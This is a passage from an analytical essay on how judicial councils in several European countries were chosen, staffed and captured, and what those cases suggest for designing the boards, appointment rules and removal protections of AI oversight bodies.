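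Three days before the vote, the Constitutional Tribunal issued an interim order in response to an application from PiS. Polskie Radio's *Poland's parliament elects judges to key judicial body* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend the process, but Bodnar argues that it covered only the absolute-majority clause. The coalition went ahead because it does not recognise the Tribunal's rulings while judges it considers unlawfully appointed sit there. PiS deputies boycotted the vote on 15 May, and the list passed by 235 to 18.

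The boycott probably helped the coalition a great deal. For 235 votes to fall short of three fifths, at least 157 other deputies would have had to vote against or abstain. PiS had won 194 seats in 2023, so if most of its deputies had attended, it could have forced the fallback round, and the coalition would have had to rely on the clause the Tribunal had suspended.

Supporters of the election say it restored independence. MEDEL, a European association of judges, called the judges' poll a celebration of self-governance. The Venice Commission had said in February that such a procedure "could represent a step in the right direction". Waldemar Żurek, the justice minister, had sat on the old council as a judge and called the 2017 changes "frightening". He rejects the charge that judges now choose themselves. In 300Polityka's *Żurek Recalls the Principles of the KRS Reform* (2026), he points out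 that the council's six parliamentarians and the president's representative all have a vote.

Opponents say that the coalition repeated the fault it had condemned. A PiS deputy told reporters that the vote was illegal and warned of possible criminal consequences, according to Notes from Poland (2026). The council's previous chair, Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka, makes a more careful argument in Rzeczpospolita's *Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka* (2026). She says she has always considered election by the Sejm constitutional, while the coalition called it unconstitutional for years and then used the same articles of the same law.

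She is right that the law gave judges no more power in 2026 than in 2018. In practice, though, the public could not learn who had backed the candidates in the 2018 election, while in 2026 thousands of judges voted for 13 of the 15 members before parliament did. But the 2026 method depends on a promise. A future majority can drop the judges' poll without amending the law, and it could cite 2026 as proof that its opponents accept the procedure.

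The return of peer choice also brought back the risk of control by insiders. By September the new council had withdrawn 13 appeals against disciplinary rulings in judges' favour, according to Rzeczpospolita's *100 dni KRS z nowym składem sędziów* (2026). One of those judges, Bartłomiej Starosta, now sits on the council. The council regards the cases as reprisals against judges who had defended the courts, and it may well be right, but any self-governing body needs a rule that keeps members out of decisions about their own cases.

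### Appointment by the executive

A body is easiest to control when a minister or president appoints its members alone. Another Polish law of 2017 gave the justice minister six months to replace court presidents and their deputies at will, without a vote or a list of nominees, and Kosař and colleagues note that he dismissed dozens. But executive appointment is also quick, cannot deadlock, and lets voters know whom to blame.

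A shortlist can make capture harder if someone independent draws it up. Poland's president has to choose the head of the Supreme Court from five candidates put forward by its judges. In May 2026, most of the judges appointed before 2018 stayed away from the meeting to select candidates, to avoid lending it legitimacy. All five candidates had joined the court on the recommendation of the contested council. The president chose one of them, who was then legally responsible for convening the newly elected council.

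### Drawing lots

A fair lottery cannot favour anyone, so anyone who wants to control the result has to control the pool of names. A lottery also needs a large pool of sound candidates. Albania has used one since its judicial reform of 2016 to choose its Justice Appointments Council, which assesses and ranks candidates for the Constitutional Court. The council's nine members are drawn by lot each year from among senior judges and prosecutors. Because the country was vetting its whole judiciary, too few of those eligible had passed for the council to work in the first two years.

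Drawing lots also limits how much a minority faction is likely to win. If a faction makes up 30% of a large pool and the lottery fills 15 seats, it will get 4.5 seats on average and have about a 5% chance of a majority. In an election, the same faction could take every seat if its members vote together and everyone else splits. Lots don't protect against a group that dominates the pool, though. A faction with 60% of the names wins a majority about 79% of the time.

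Giorgia Meloni's government in Italy proposed choosing council members by lot to curb the *correnti*, the factions within the judiciary. Its constitutional amendment would have split the Superior Council of the Magistracy into one council for judges and one for prosecutors. In each council, two thirds of the members drawn by lot would have come from the whole body of judges or prosecutors, and one third from a list of law professors and lawyers compiled by parliament. A separate disciplinary court would have taken over misconduct cases.

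Supporters argued that judges chosen by lot would owe no faction a favour, so promotions would depend less on faction membership. The national association of magistrates and most of the opposition replied that judges would lose the right to choose their representatives, and that a random member might lack the skill and standing to resist a minister. They also objected that judges would be chosen by chance alone, while politicians would first decide which outsiders could enter the draw. A parliamentary majority would then face a divided group of judges with a group of its own choosing.

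Italian constitutional amendments that pass with less than two thirds in parliament can go to a referendum, which lets voters make the final decision instead of the same parliamentary majority. In March 2026 about 54% voted against an amendment that included choosing judicial council members by lot. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought about selection by lot, because they had to accept or reject the whole package, including the separation of judges' and prosecutors' careers, and many treated the ballot as a verdict on Meloni.

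### Who names the people in AI oversight

The AI bodies mostly use the method that costs least to control. Counting the separate actors who must agree to an appointment gives a rough rating:

| Body | How it gets its head or members | Actors who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The government chooses the head | 1 |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission chooses the head | 1 |
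| EU scientific panel | The Commission selects the experts | 1 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them | 2 |

No statute governs the choice of the UK institute's head. In 2023 the Prime Minister and the technology secretary picked Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce that became the institute. Civil service law generally requires open competition on merit, which limits favouritism but gives nobody outside the government a veto. The Commission appoints the head of the EU AI Office, as it does its other directors, without a vote in the European Parliament.

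The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. The AI Act requires its members to be independent of AI developers, and the Commission has capped their number at 60. The Commission has to consult the member states' representatives on the size of the panel but chooses the experts itself, so they depend for their seats on the institution they are meant to warn.

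The UN panel rates highest. The Secretary-General proposed the 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments voted on the whole list, as Polish deputies do, so the proposer had most of the influence over individual names. But the proposer and the voters answer to different people, unlike the committee and the majority in the Sejm. The count in the table is only useful if it treats two offices under the same party as one actor.

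Britain and the EU already use stronger rules for other bodies. The Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster. The European Central Bank proposes a candidate for the EU's chief banking supervisor, the European Parliament approves the choice, and the member states' ministers make the appointment. A rule like the first would raise the UK institute's rating to two, though governing parties usually hold a majority on the committee. A rule like the second would give the AI Office a rating of three, but the Office would probably have to leave the Commission first.

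A parliamentary supermajority requirement would work differently in the UK and the EU. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024, with about a third of the vote. It could have met a three-fifths threshold (390 seats) alone, but would have needed votes from other parties to reach two thirds (434). In the European Parliament, the largest group won 188 of 720 seats, so any threshold above one half needs several groups.

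Peer election would give the industry control of an AI oversight body, and choosing members by lot carries a milder form of the same risk. If 60% of the qualified experts have ties to developers, a random panel of 15 will usually have a majority with such ties. Officials would have to screen candidates for conflicts of interest before drawing names, and those officials would need as much protection from capture as the panel.

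Drawing lots is a poor way to choose the head of an institute, who has to manage staff and negotiate with developers, but it works better for assigning particular jobs. A developer that hires its own third-party auditor can avoid the strict ones, which gives auditors a reason to seem lenient. If a regulator instead drew the auditor for each model at random from an approved list, the developer could not choose a lenient one, and auditors would lose that incentive. The developer could still lobby over who gets onto the list.

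## Who sits on the body

The law that creates a judicial council must specify who is eligible for each seat and who appoints the members. The European template gives judges at least half the seats, which drafters expected would keep governments from controlling the council. In several countries, it also let a few senior judges take control because the other members lacked the votes to stop them.

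### Why judges got the majority

According to Kosař and colleagues, reformers favored councils made up mainly of judges because judges knew what courts needed and did not face elections. Reformers also assumed, mostly without saying so, that judges would never want to damage judicial independence, so nobody took care to make councils independent of judges. In *Beyond Judicial Councils* (2018), Kosař recalls that only a few years earlier people had treated such councils as a cure for almost every problem in running courts.

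A judicial council can be captured from within when some judges control the careers of others, because whoever leads the council can reward friends and wear down critics. Members chosen by their peers also return to the bench when their terms end, which gives them a reason to avoid reforms their colleagues would dislike.

A faction can control a council without holding a majority of its seats. On a 15-seat council with nine judges, a group of five judges can decide the judges' common position. If all nine then vote together, that group controls the council with a third of the seats.

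### The Czech Republic and Slovakia

Czechoslovakia split at the end of 1992, and for ten years both successor states kept the court system they had inherited, in which the justice ministry shared power with the presidents of individual courts. Slovakia wrote a judicial council into its constitution in 2001, and the council was fully operating by 2003. The Czech Republic never created one. Otakar Motejl, justice minister from 1998 to 2000, tried to create one, but he had earlier dismissed five court officials, and court leaders he had antagonised helped defeat the plan.

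Kosař compared the two countries in a 2016 book, *Perils of Judicial Self-Government in Transitional Societies*. *Perils of Sloganised Constitutional Concepts Notably that of ‘Judicial Independence’* (Iancu, 2017) reviews the book and describes its method. Kosař defined accountability broadly, as any good or bad consequence a judge expects from someone with power over her if she strays too far from accepted standards. This includes punishments such as disciplinary motions and demotion, rewards such as promotion or a temporary post at a higher court, and tools that can work either way, such as pay bonuses and case assignments. He then traced how each country used these tools in 1993–2002, before Slovakia's council was working, and in 2003–2010.

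In Slovakia, disciplinary motions against judges rose sharply as soon as the council was fully working. Few of them ended in a harsh penalty, and Iancu, following Kosař, concludes that their main purpose was to harass judges. Allies of the court leadership received bonuses and easier or more interesting cases. Power moved from the ministry to the council, which in effect meant the president of the Supreme Court, who chaired it, and his allies among the court presidents.

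Czech disciplinary bodies imposed severe penalties, including removal from the profession. But the ministry and the court presidents kept each other in check, the Constitutional Court sometimes intervened, and neither side could take over. Kosař admits this arrangement was clumsier than the Slovak one.

Štefan Harabin gained the most in Slovakia. He had led the Supreme Court from 1998 to 2003, and Vladimír Mečiar's party made him justice minister in 2006. In 2009 the council elected him president of the Supreme Court again, which also made him chair of the council. That year the council suspended Peter Paluda, a Supreme Court judge who had filed a criminal complaint against Harabin, and withheld half his pay. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that Slovakia had denied Paluda access to a court to challenge the suspension. About a hundred judges signed an open letter in 2009 against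 the misuse of disciplinary proceedings. Harabin failed to win another term in 2014, and a constitutional amendment that year separated the two posts.

Judges chose only eight of the council's 18 members. The Supreme Court president held a seat by right, and parliament, the government and the head of state chose three members each. Judges still held a majority because politicians often appointed judges to their seats. Some of those judges told Kosař's team that they would never vote in open conflict with the politician who had nominated them. So a leader like Harabin, who had just left the cabinet, could build support among both the judges' and the politicians' appointees.

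### What two countries can show

Kosař compares how the courts changed in Slovakia and in the Czech Republic over the same years. If the two court systems would otherwise have developed alike, the difference between those changes is the effect of the council. Kosař called this comparison "the closest we can get to a natural experiment", which may be fair for a question about whole court systems.

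Even so, only Slovakia adopted a council, and anything else that happened there after 2002 could explain the result. The most obvious alternative explanation is Harabin himself. He was justice minister from 2006 to 2009, and Slovak ministers could also file disciplinary motions, so part of the rise may have come from the ministry's old powers rather than the council. Slovak judges also received large bonuses, which gave their superiors an unusually effective way to pressure them. And the two judiciaries may not have been equally independent at the start. The European Commission found no problem with Czech judicial independence in 1997, when Slovakia was still under Mečiar.

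The counts are also hard to interpret on their own, because a rise in disciplinary motions could mean that someone had begun to take misconduct seriously. Iancu points out that Kosař needs anecdotes about individual cases to show that the motions were harassment, and calls this the book's weak spot.

The comparison establishes that a council close to the European template can fall under the control of senior judges, and it shows how. It gives much weaker support to Kosař's wider prediction that a strong council in a hierarchical civil-law judiciary will tend to empower judicial leaders who then protect their own privileges. Testing that prediction requires evidence from other countries.

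### Georgia

Georgia's High Council of Justice has 15 members. A conference of judges elects eight, the president of the Supreme Court is automatically a member, parliament elects five and the country's president appoints one. After a change of government in 2012, reformers wanted to free the courts from the executive, which had dominated them. A 2013 law gave ordinary judges more freedom to nominate and elect their eight members. Constitutional amendments later transferred the power to nominate Supreme Court judges from the country's president to the council.

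A network of senior judges, many of whom had prospered under the old government, gained control through these elections. Critics call the network the clan and say its leaders are Mikheil Chinchaladze, long the head of the Tbilisi appeal court, and Levan Murusidze, a former secretary of the council. In 2023 the US State Department barred both men from entering the United States, alleging significant corruption, which they denied.

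Georgia's judicial council shows how a peer election can become circular. The council appoints judges and court presidents, who then elect eight of its 15 members. After a few rounds, a group that has won once has appointed many of its own voters, and a judge who opposes it has to campaign among colleagues who owe it their posts. Appointments need ten votes, but the eight elected judges and the chief justice hold nine, so they need only one more.

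Politicians also helped the leading judges stay in control. In December 2019 the ruling party's majority in parliament appointed 14 of the council's nominees to the Supreme Court for life, over objections from the opposition and foreign observers. A government that gets on with the leading judges has little reason to break their hold, so insider capture and political capture can support each other.

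Georgian Court Watch, a local monitoring group, recommended in 2023 that non-judges hold a majority on the council and that the law restrict the chief justice's automatic seat. These changes would weaken the network. But parliament elects most of the non-judges, so without a new way of choosing them, a non-judge majority would probably give the ruling party control of the council.

### Romania

Romania adopted the European template in 2003 and went further than most countries, with judges and prosecutors electing 14 of the 19 members of its Superior Council of Magistracy. Three officials, including the justice minister, sit by right but cannot vote when the council handles discipline. The two civil society representatives may attend only full meetings, not those of the separate sections for judges and prosecutors.

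Romania's judicial council is designed to guard against domination by senior judges. Four of its nine elected judges come from the two lowest levels of court, and its president serves a single year. In 2017 Iancu used Romania as a counterexample to Kosař, arguing that the trouble there came from a closed profession that kept demanding more autonomy, rather than from a small group of court presidents.

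Outsiders found it almost impossible to change the council's membership. One proposed constitutional amendment would have cut the number of judges from nine to five and raised the number of political appointees to six. Another would have increased the number of civil society members from two to four. The Constitutional Court rejected both as threats to judicial independence. In 2013 it also struck down the procedure that let judges and prosecutors recall their own representatives.

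In December 2025 the investigative outlet Recorder released a documentary, *Justiție capturată* ("Captured Justice"), in which magistrates alleged that a group around Lia Savonea, the president of the High Court, controlled the courts through promotions, transfers and discipline. Savonea had presided over the council in 2019, and its section for judges had chosen her to lead the High Court a few months before the film. When the leadership of the Bucharest appeal court held a press conference to answer the allegations, Raluca Moroșanu, a judge on that court, stood up to support the colleagues who had spoken out. Thousands of people protested, and hundreds of judges and prosecutors signed a statement of solidarity.

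President Nicușor Dan then announced that magistrates would vote in January 2026 on whether the council served the public interest or a group within the judiciary. He said its members should go if magistrates chose the second answer. Because of the 2013 ruling, such a vote could only shame them into resigning. The dispute coincided with a fight over the government's plan to cut magistrates' pensions, so each side could doubt the other's motives. The allegations rest on testimony, but if they are right, Romania by 2025 resembled Slovakia much more than Iancu had found, and reserving seats for lower courts did not prevent this.

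### Four ways to divide the seats

Kosař and colleagues sort councils by who chooses the members and who holds most of the seats. The result is four ideal types, meaning simplified models that real councils resemble to varying degrees:

| Type | Who chooses | Who holds most seats | Nearest example | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-controlled | Judges | Judges | The European template | Insider capture |
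| Politician-controlled | Parliament or government | Politicians or people loyal to them, often judges | Poland after 2017 | Political capture |
| Inter-branch | Each branch of government picks a third | Nobody | Slovakia, roughly | One party controls two branches, or nobody can agree |
| Fourth-branch | All three branches and outside bodies | Non-judges | None in pure form | Little record yet |

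In a parliamentary system, the inter-branch type is less balanced than it looks, because the same party usually controls the government and the parliament and so can pick two thirds of the members. The fourth-branch type takes its name from a theory of institutions such as electoral commissions, central banks and auditors, which many constitutions place outside the legislature, executive and courts. Kosař and colleagues say a task belongs in such a body if it protects a constitutional value that should not change with each election, the ruling majority may have a short-term interest in neglecting the task, and carrying it out still needs political judgement. They argue that governing courts meets all three conditions.

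On such a council, the three branches of government would share the choice of members with bodies like bar associations, law schools, the ombudsman, the audit office or the central bank. Some members would be economists or managers, since judges rarely know how to plan a budget or run a recruitment process. One of the non-judges would chair the council. Members would act as trustees who follow their own judgement, rather than as agents of whoever sent them, as on an inter-branch council. Anyone who wanted to control the council would have to win over several professions.

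Kosař and colleagues present this as a theoretical argument and acknowledge that such bodies have a mixed record elsewhere. Ireland's new council comes closest, but it has not yet faced a hostile government.

Supporters of the European standard can reasonably reply that a government bent on control would want judges to be a minority on the council, and that parliament usually has some say over the other members. Outside bodies that choose members can be pressured too. In Hungary, most universities now belong to foundations whose boards Orbán's government filled with its allies, so a seat chosen by a law school would not have been safe there. The case for the European standard also fits Vallbé's finding that governments obeyed courts more where judges dominated a strong council and politics were transparent.

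The standard has also become less rigid. The Consultative Council of European Judges still asks that most members be judges chosen by their peers, but in 2021 it accepted that parliament and government could take part in choosing the rest. The Venice Commission has warned that unrestrained self-government may produce a self-serving judiciary.

One camp fears the government and the other fears senior judges, so whether judges should hold a majority depends on the country. A majority of judges may be the only protection available at short notice when a government is attacking the courts, but it also protects senior judges when they are the threat. A council that must withstand both threats needs enough judges to resist a government but too few to rule alone, so neither judges nor other members can hold a majority.

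### A FINRA for AI

In AI oversight, the companies that build the models take the profession's place, and American policymakers spent much of 2026 debating how many seats to give them. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry. FINRA regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

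In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that developers of the most capable models share them with the body for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the US. Industry would provide most of the funding. Developers would help write the first tests, and the body would later build its own and keep them secret from the companies. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

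The essay promises seats for independent technical experts and open-source representatives but doesn't specify how many. Hassabis was more specific in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describing a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

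If the rules do not define independence, former employees of AI companies could fill the independent seats. Turing Award winners may have excellent judgement and still have ties to these companies. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google for a decade, Yann LeCun led AI research at Meta, and John Hennessy, who shared the 2017 award, became chair of Google's parent company in 2018.

FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Even so, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the whole board away from public priorities. If the public majority is only one seat, it disappears when a single public governor adopts the industry's views.

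Under FINRA's by-laws, anyone who worked for a broker within the past year counts as industry, so a former executive can become a public governor fairly soon after leaving. The board also appoints its own public governors, on the advice of a nominating committee. This resembles a milder form of Georgia's circular elections, because the public governors owe their seats to the board they are supposed to restrain.

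A separate criticism is that FINRA is too soft on brokers. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who accuses FINRA of serving the firms that fund it, and Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who says some large firms find the fines cheaper than compliance. SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, though SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. This finding is suggestive, but SLCG advises firms that work on securities lawsuits. It also doesn't show that the board's make-up caused any leniency, since the industry's money could have the same effect.

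Critics of the AI version disagree about what to change:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who directs the non-profit LawZero, wants a firm timetable for making the tests mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.
- Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but not as a substitute for public oversight.
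- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).
- The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears the opposite of industry capture. It describes how Congress and the SEC gradually took over securities self-regulation, and proposes several specialised private bodies, each under a different agency, in place of one.

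Cato's legal argument implies a limit on what any board can do. Courts have let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say, and a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. So a federal agency would probably have to make or confirm any decision to keep a model off the market. Who sits on the board would mainly affect what the tests measure and how the results are presented, and the agency could still come under political control.

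The proposal drew wide support at first. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it, and David Sacks, who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, with the new body reporting to the SEC. That plan would have given technology companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting the standards, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

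Officials then circulated a draft executive order, which had stalled by late August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). On 29 September the White House instead announced a pact that leaves enforcement to the companies and sets no penalties (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026). A White House task force followed within days (Council on Foreign Relations, *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*), and Gold reported in mid-October that it had adopted its charter (*White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Hassabis had hoped a standards body would be running before the end of the year, but the US still had none in early December.

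### Dividing the seats on an AI board

AI companies can claim seats because of their expertise, as judges did on judicial councils, but an AI standards body exists to restrain those companies. The industry is also very concentrated. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, whereas FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so small brokers can balance large ones. The AI companies' representatives would know one another well and share most of their interests in regulation.

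A board of 15 could be divided like this:

| Group | Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | The companies, with one seat for open-source developers |
| Government | 4 | Two by US agencies, two by allied governments |
| Independent scientists | 4 | National academies and scientific societies |
| The public | 4 | Consumer, labour and civil rights organisations |

If a decision needs eight votes, the developers and one other group cannot win together, because they have only seven. Any two of the other groups can outvote everyone else. The risk is an alliance between the government and public seats, so the government must not choose the public members. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups so that other countries and ordinary people have a reason to trust the results. An American administration may well refuse to give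 foreign governments a vote, in which case it should take two seats and leave the other two to scientists and the public.

Four scientists who all came to favour the industry would still leave it one vote short. A fifth such member would give it that vote, so the rules also need a longer break than FINRA's single year between working for a developer and holding an independent seat. A permanent ban would go too far. Few people understand these models without having worked for a company that builds them, and a government could use a ban to exclude experts it dislikes. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, the federal testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

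Developers should probably vote on general standards but not on particular models. There are so few companies that a developer's representative would have a stake in every model, and could gain by passing their employer's or delaying a rival's. Representatives could still explain the technology and challenge tests they think are wrong. Decisions on models would need seven votes from the remaining 12 members, and no group would have enough votes to decide alone.

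## Length of terms and rules on removal

Dividing a board's seats among several groups achieves little if a government can remove the members whenever it likes. Four common rules on tenure make that harder.

A fixed term sets how many years a member serves. Without one, the appointer can quietly drop a member after an awkward decision. Staggered terms stop a government from replacing every member at once after winning one election. Members who can be reappointed have a reason to please whoever makes that decision, especially in their last year or two, and a non-renewable term removes that reason. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, serve a single 12-year term. Under removal for cause, an appointer may dismiss a member only on grounds listed in law, usually serious misconduct or incapacity.

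All of these rules have drawbacks. Long terms protect a captured board as well as an honest one. Members who cannot serve again start thinking about their next job, which in AI may well be with a company they oversee. A rule that members can be dismissed only for cause gives them little protection if the minister who wants a member gone also decides whether the cause is real.

### How long a government has to wait

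Suppose a board has evenly staggered terms of T years, so that a fraction 1/T of the seats falls vacant each year. A new government starts with no allies on the board and fills a share *a* of the vacancies with people loyal to it. After t years it holds a share at/T of the seats, until every seat has been refilled at T years and its share settles at *a*. If *a* is more than one half, the government gains a majority after T/(2a) years. Otherwise it never does.

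On a board of 15, a majority means eight seats. The formula gives the time to reach seven and a half, so the wait for a whole eighth seat is slightly longer:

| Share of vacancies the government fills | Wait with six-year terms | Wait with nine-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 years (3.2 for eight seats) | 4.5 years (4.8) |
| Three quarters | 4 years (4.3) | 6 years (6.4) |
| 60% | 5 years (5.3) | 7.5 years (8) |
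| Half or less | Never | Never |

Boards usually renew their seats in blocks. With six-year terms, five seats on a 15-member board might fall vacant every two years. A government that filled every vacancy would need two rounds to appoint a majority, which would take two to four years, depending on when it took office.

Terms protect a board best when a government must wait longer than one parliament to appoint a majority. If the government fills every vacancy, terms must exceed eight years where parliaments last four, and ten where they last five. Limiting the government's share of appointments is usually easier than lengthening terms. Cutting that share from 100% to 60% lengthens the wait by two thirds, as much as raising terms from six years to ten would.

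In the model, members serve out their terms. If one opponent of the government with the longest left to serve also resigned each year from the board with nine-year terms, the government would gain five seats by expiry and three by resignation, giving it a majority in three years instead of 4.8. A government that can make members' working lives unpleasant therefore has some control over how soon it gains a majority.

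Staggering also has no effect if all the terms end on the same day, because whoever has enough votes that day can fill every seat at once. A law that ends all the terms early has the same effect, except that the government picks the day.

### Poland's joint term

The judges on Poland's National Council of the Judiciary used to hold individual four-year terms, which began and ended on different dates. In 2017, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament could choose these members and that they had to share one joint term. The Law and Justice government relied on that ruling for its December law, which introduced a joint term and ended the existing individual terms.

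Jan Grzęda, a judge of Poland's Supreme Administrative Court, joined the National Council of the Judiciary in January 2016 and expected to serve until January 2020. His term ended on 6 March 2018, the day the Sejm elected the new members. He received no official notice, and no Polish court could hear a challenge. If the old terms had been evenly spread, a government that filled every vacancy would have needed about two years to replace most of the council's 15 judges, but the new law let parliament replace them in one vote.

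Grzęda took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. He was still a judge, so the Court first had to decide whether Article 6 of the European Convention, which guarantees the right to a fair trial, covered a dispute over losing a seat on the council. Kosař and Leloup report in *Saying Less is Sometimes More (even in Rule-of-Law Cases)* that the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest bench, ruled for him in March 2022 by sixteen votes to one.

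In *Grzęda*, the European Court of Human Rights used a test from an earlier Finnish case, *Eskelinen*. Under this test, a state may keep a public servant's employment dispute out of court only if national law excludes access and the exclusion rests on objective grounds in the state's interest. The European Court accepted that a law can exclude access implicitly as well as explicitly. It then found that Poland's exclusion had no such grounds, because the reform had damaged the council's independence. The violation was the lack of judicial review. Strasbourg Observers (2022), a legal blog, describes *Grzęda* as the Grand Chamber's first judgment on Poland's judicial reforms.

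The judgment came too late to help Grzęda, whose term would have expired two years earlier. The Court also held that its finding of a violation was enough compensation for the non-financial harm. Notes from Poland's *Poland violated rights of judge removed as part of government reforms* (2022) reports that, the week before the judgment, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled parts of Article 6 incompatible with the Polish constitution. Many saw the Tribunal as under the ruling party's influence. In May 2022 the Sejm elected the next set of members under the same law. The Court considered the election procedure again in *Wałęsa v. Poland*, decided in November 2023, which Piątek's *Restoring the Rule of Law in Poland* discusses.

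Council members in other European states can now cite *Grzęda* when a government ends their terms without letting them go to court. But the ruling protects access to a judge, and a government that allows a hearing may still win the case. Reformers are also tempted to end terms early. The first bill that Donald Tusk's coalition passed to restore election by judges never took effect, but it would have ended the sitting members' terms on the argument that parliament had elected them unconstitutionally.

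### Hungary's renamed court

Hungary had already removed an office-holder without dismissing him. In 2009 its parliament elected András Baka, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, to a six-year term as president of the Supreme Court, which also made him head of the judicial council of the time. Baka publicly criticised several of the Orbán government's plans for the courts, including one to lower judges' mandatory retirement age from 70 to 62.

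The new constitution that took effect on 1 January 2012 renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, its historical name. The transitional rules ended Baka's term as president on that date, three and a half years early. Parliament had also required candidates for the new presidency to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary. Time at an international court did not count, so Baka could not stand. He stayed on as an ordinary judge of the Kúria.

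In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the Grand Chamber found that Hungary had denied Baka access to a court and had violated his freedom of expression by punishing him for his public criticism. The second finding goes further than *Grzęda* because it concerned the reason for the removal as well as the lack of a remedy. The Court awarded Baka €70,000 in damages, but he did not return to his post because his original term had ended a year earlier and a successor held it. Years later, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out judgments, was still pressing Hungary to give senior judges a way to contest their removal.

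Hungary used the same method on a regulator. On the same day in 2012, it replaced the office of data protection commissioner with a new authority, cutting short András Jóri's six-year term. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, reasoning that the threat of early removal might lead an authority into "prior compliance" with politicians. This judgment may matter more for AI than the two from Strasbourg, because it concerned a technical regulator and because the Court considered how the threat would affect the office while its holder was still in place.

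### Slovakia's recall rule

Poland and Hungary had to change the law to remove people before their terms ended, but since December 2020 Slovakia's constitution has let whoever chose a member of the judicial council recall that member at any time, without proving misconduct. The coalition behind the amendment had won power that year on a promise to fight corruption, after messages from a businessman's phone exposed his dealings with judges. A recall rule would let it remove members who protected such people.

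The rule was still in force when Robert Fico, an opponent of the government that introduced it, returned as prime minister in October 2023. In 2024 parliament recalled Ján Mazák, the chair of Slovakia's judicial council, before his five-year term was over. No judgment comparable to *Grzęda* or *Baka* followed. The European Commission had already recommended in its yearly rule-of-law reports that Slovakia protect council members better against dismissal.

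Judges now elect nine of the council's 18 members. A party that controls parliament and the government chooses six of the others, so it can replace a third of the council at once. With a friendly president it can replace half, one seat short of a majority. Peter Pellegrini, an ally of Fico, became president in June 2024. The judges' seats are now the main obstacle to political capture. The rule also affects members who keep their seats, because anyone who votes against the politician who nominated them can lose the seat the next day.

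The case for recall is reasonable because Romanian magistrates who lost confidence in their council had no way to remove it. But whoever appoints members should not also hold the power to recall them. An independent tribunal that can remove members on listed grounds would address the problem in Romania without giving Slovakia's politicians a way to control members.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five members with staggered seven-year terms. A president who filled every vacancy would need about three and a half years to replace a majority. Until 2026 a president could remove a commissioner early only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because of his policy priorities, and she sued.

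On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the restriction on removing commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that independent agencies had relied on for 91 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The 1935 Court had treated the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, so the president did not need full control of it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that anyone who uses some of it must answer to him, which he can ensure only if he can remove them at will. The Court counted the FTC's power to issue binding rules, decide cases and sue companies as executive.

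Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent objected that no clause of the Constitution deals with removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be exempt. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her post. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding removal protection for Fed governors because of the bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (Michigan Public, 2026) adds that the vote was 5 to 4 and that Cook stays only until the lower courts have finished. Under any of these readings, a new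 AI agency would struggle to claim the Fed's exemption because it would have no history to support the claim.

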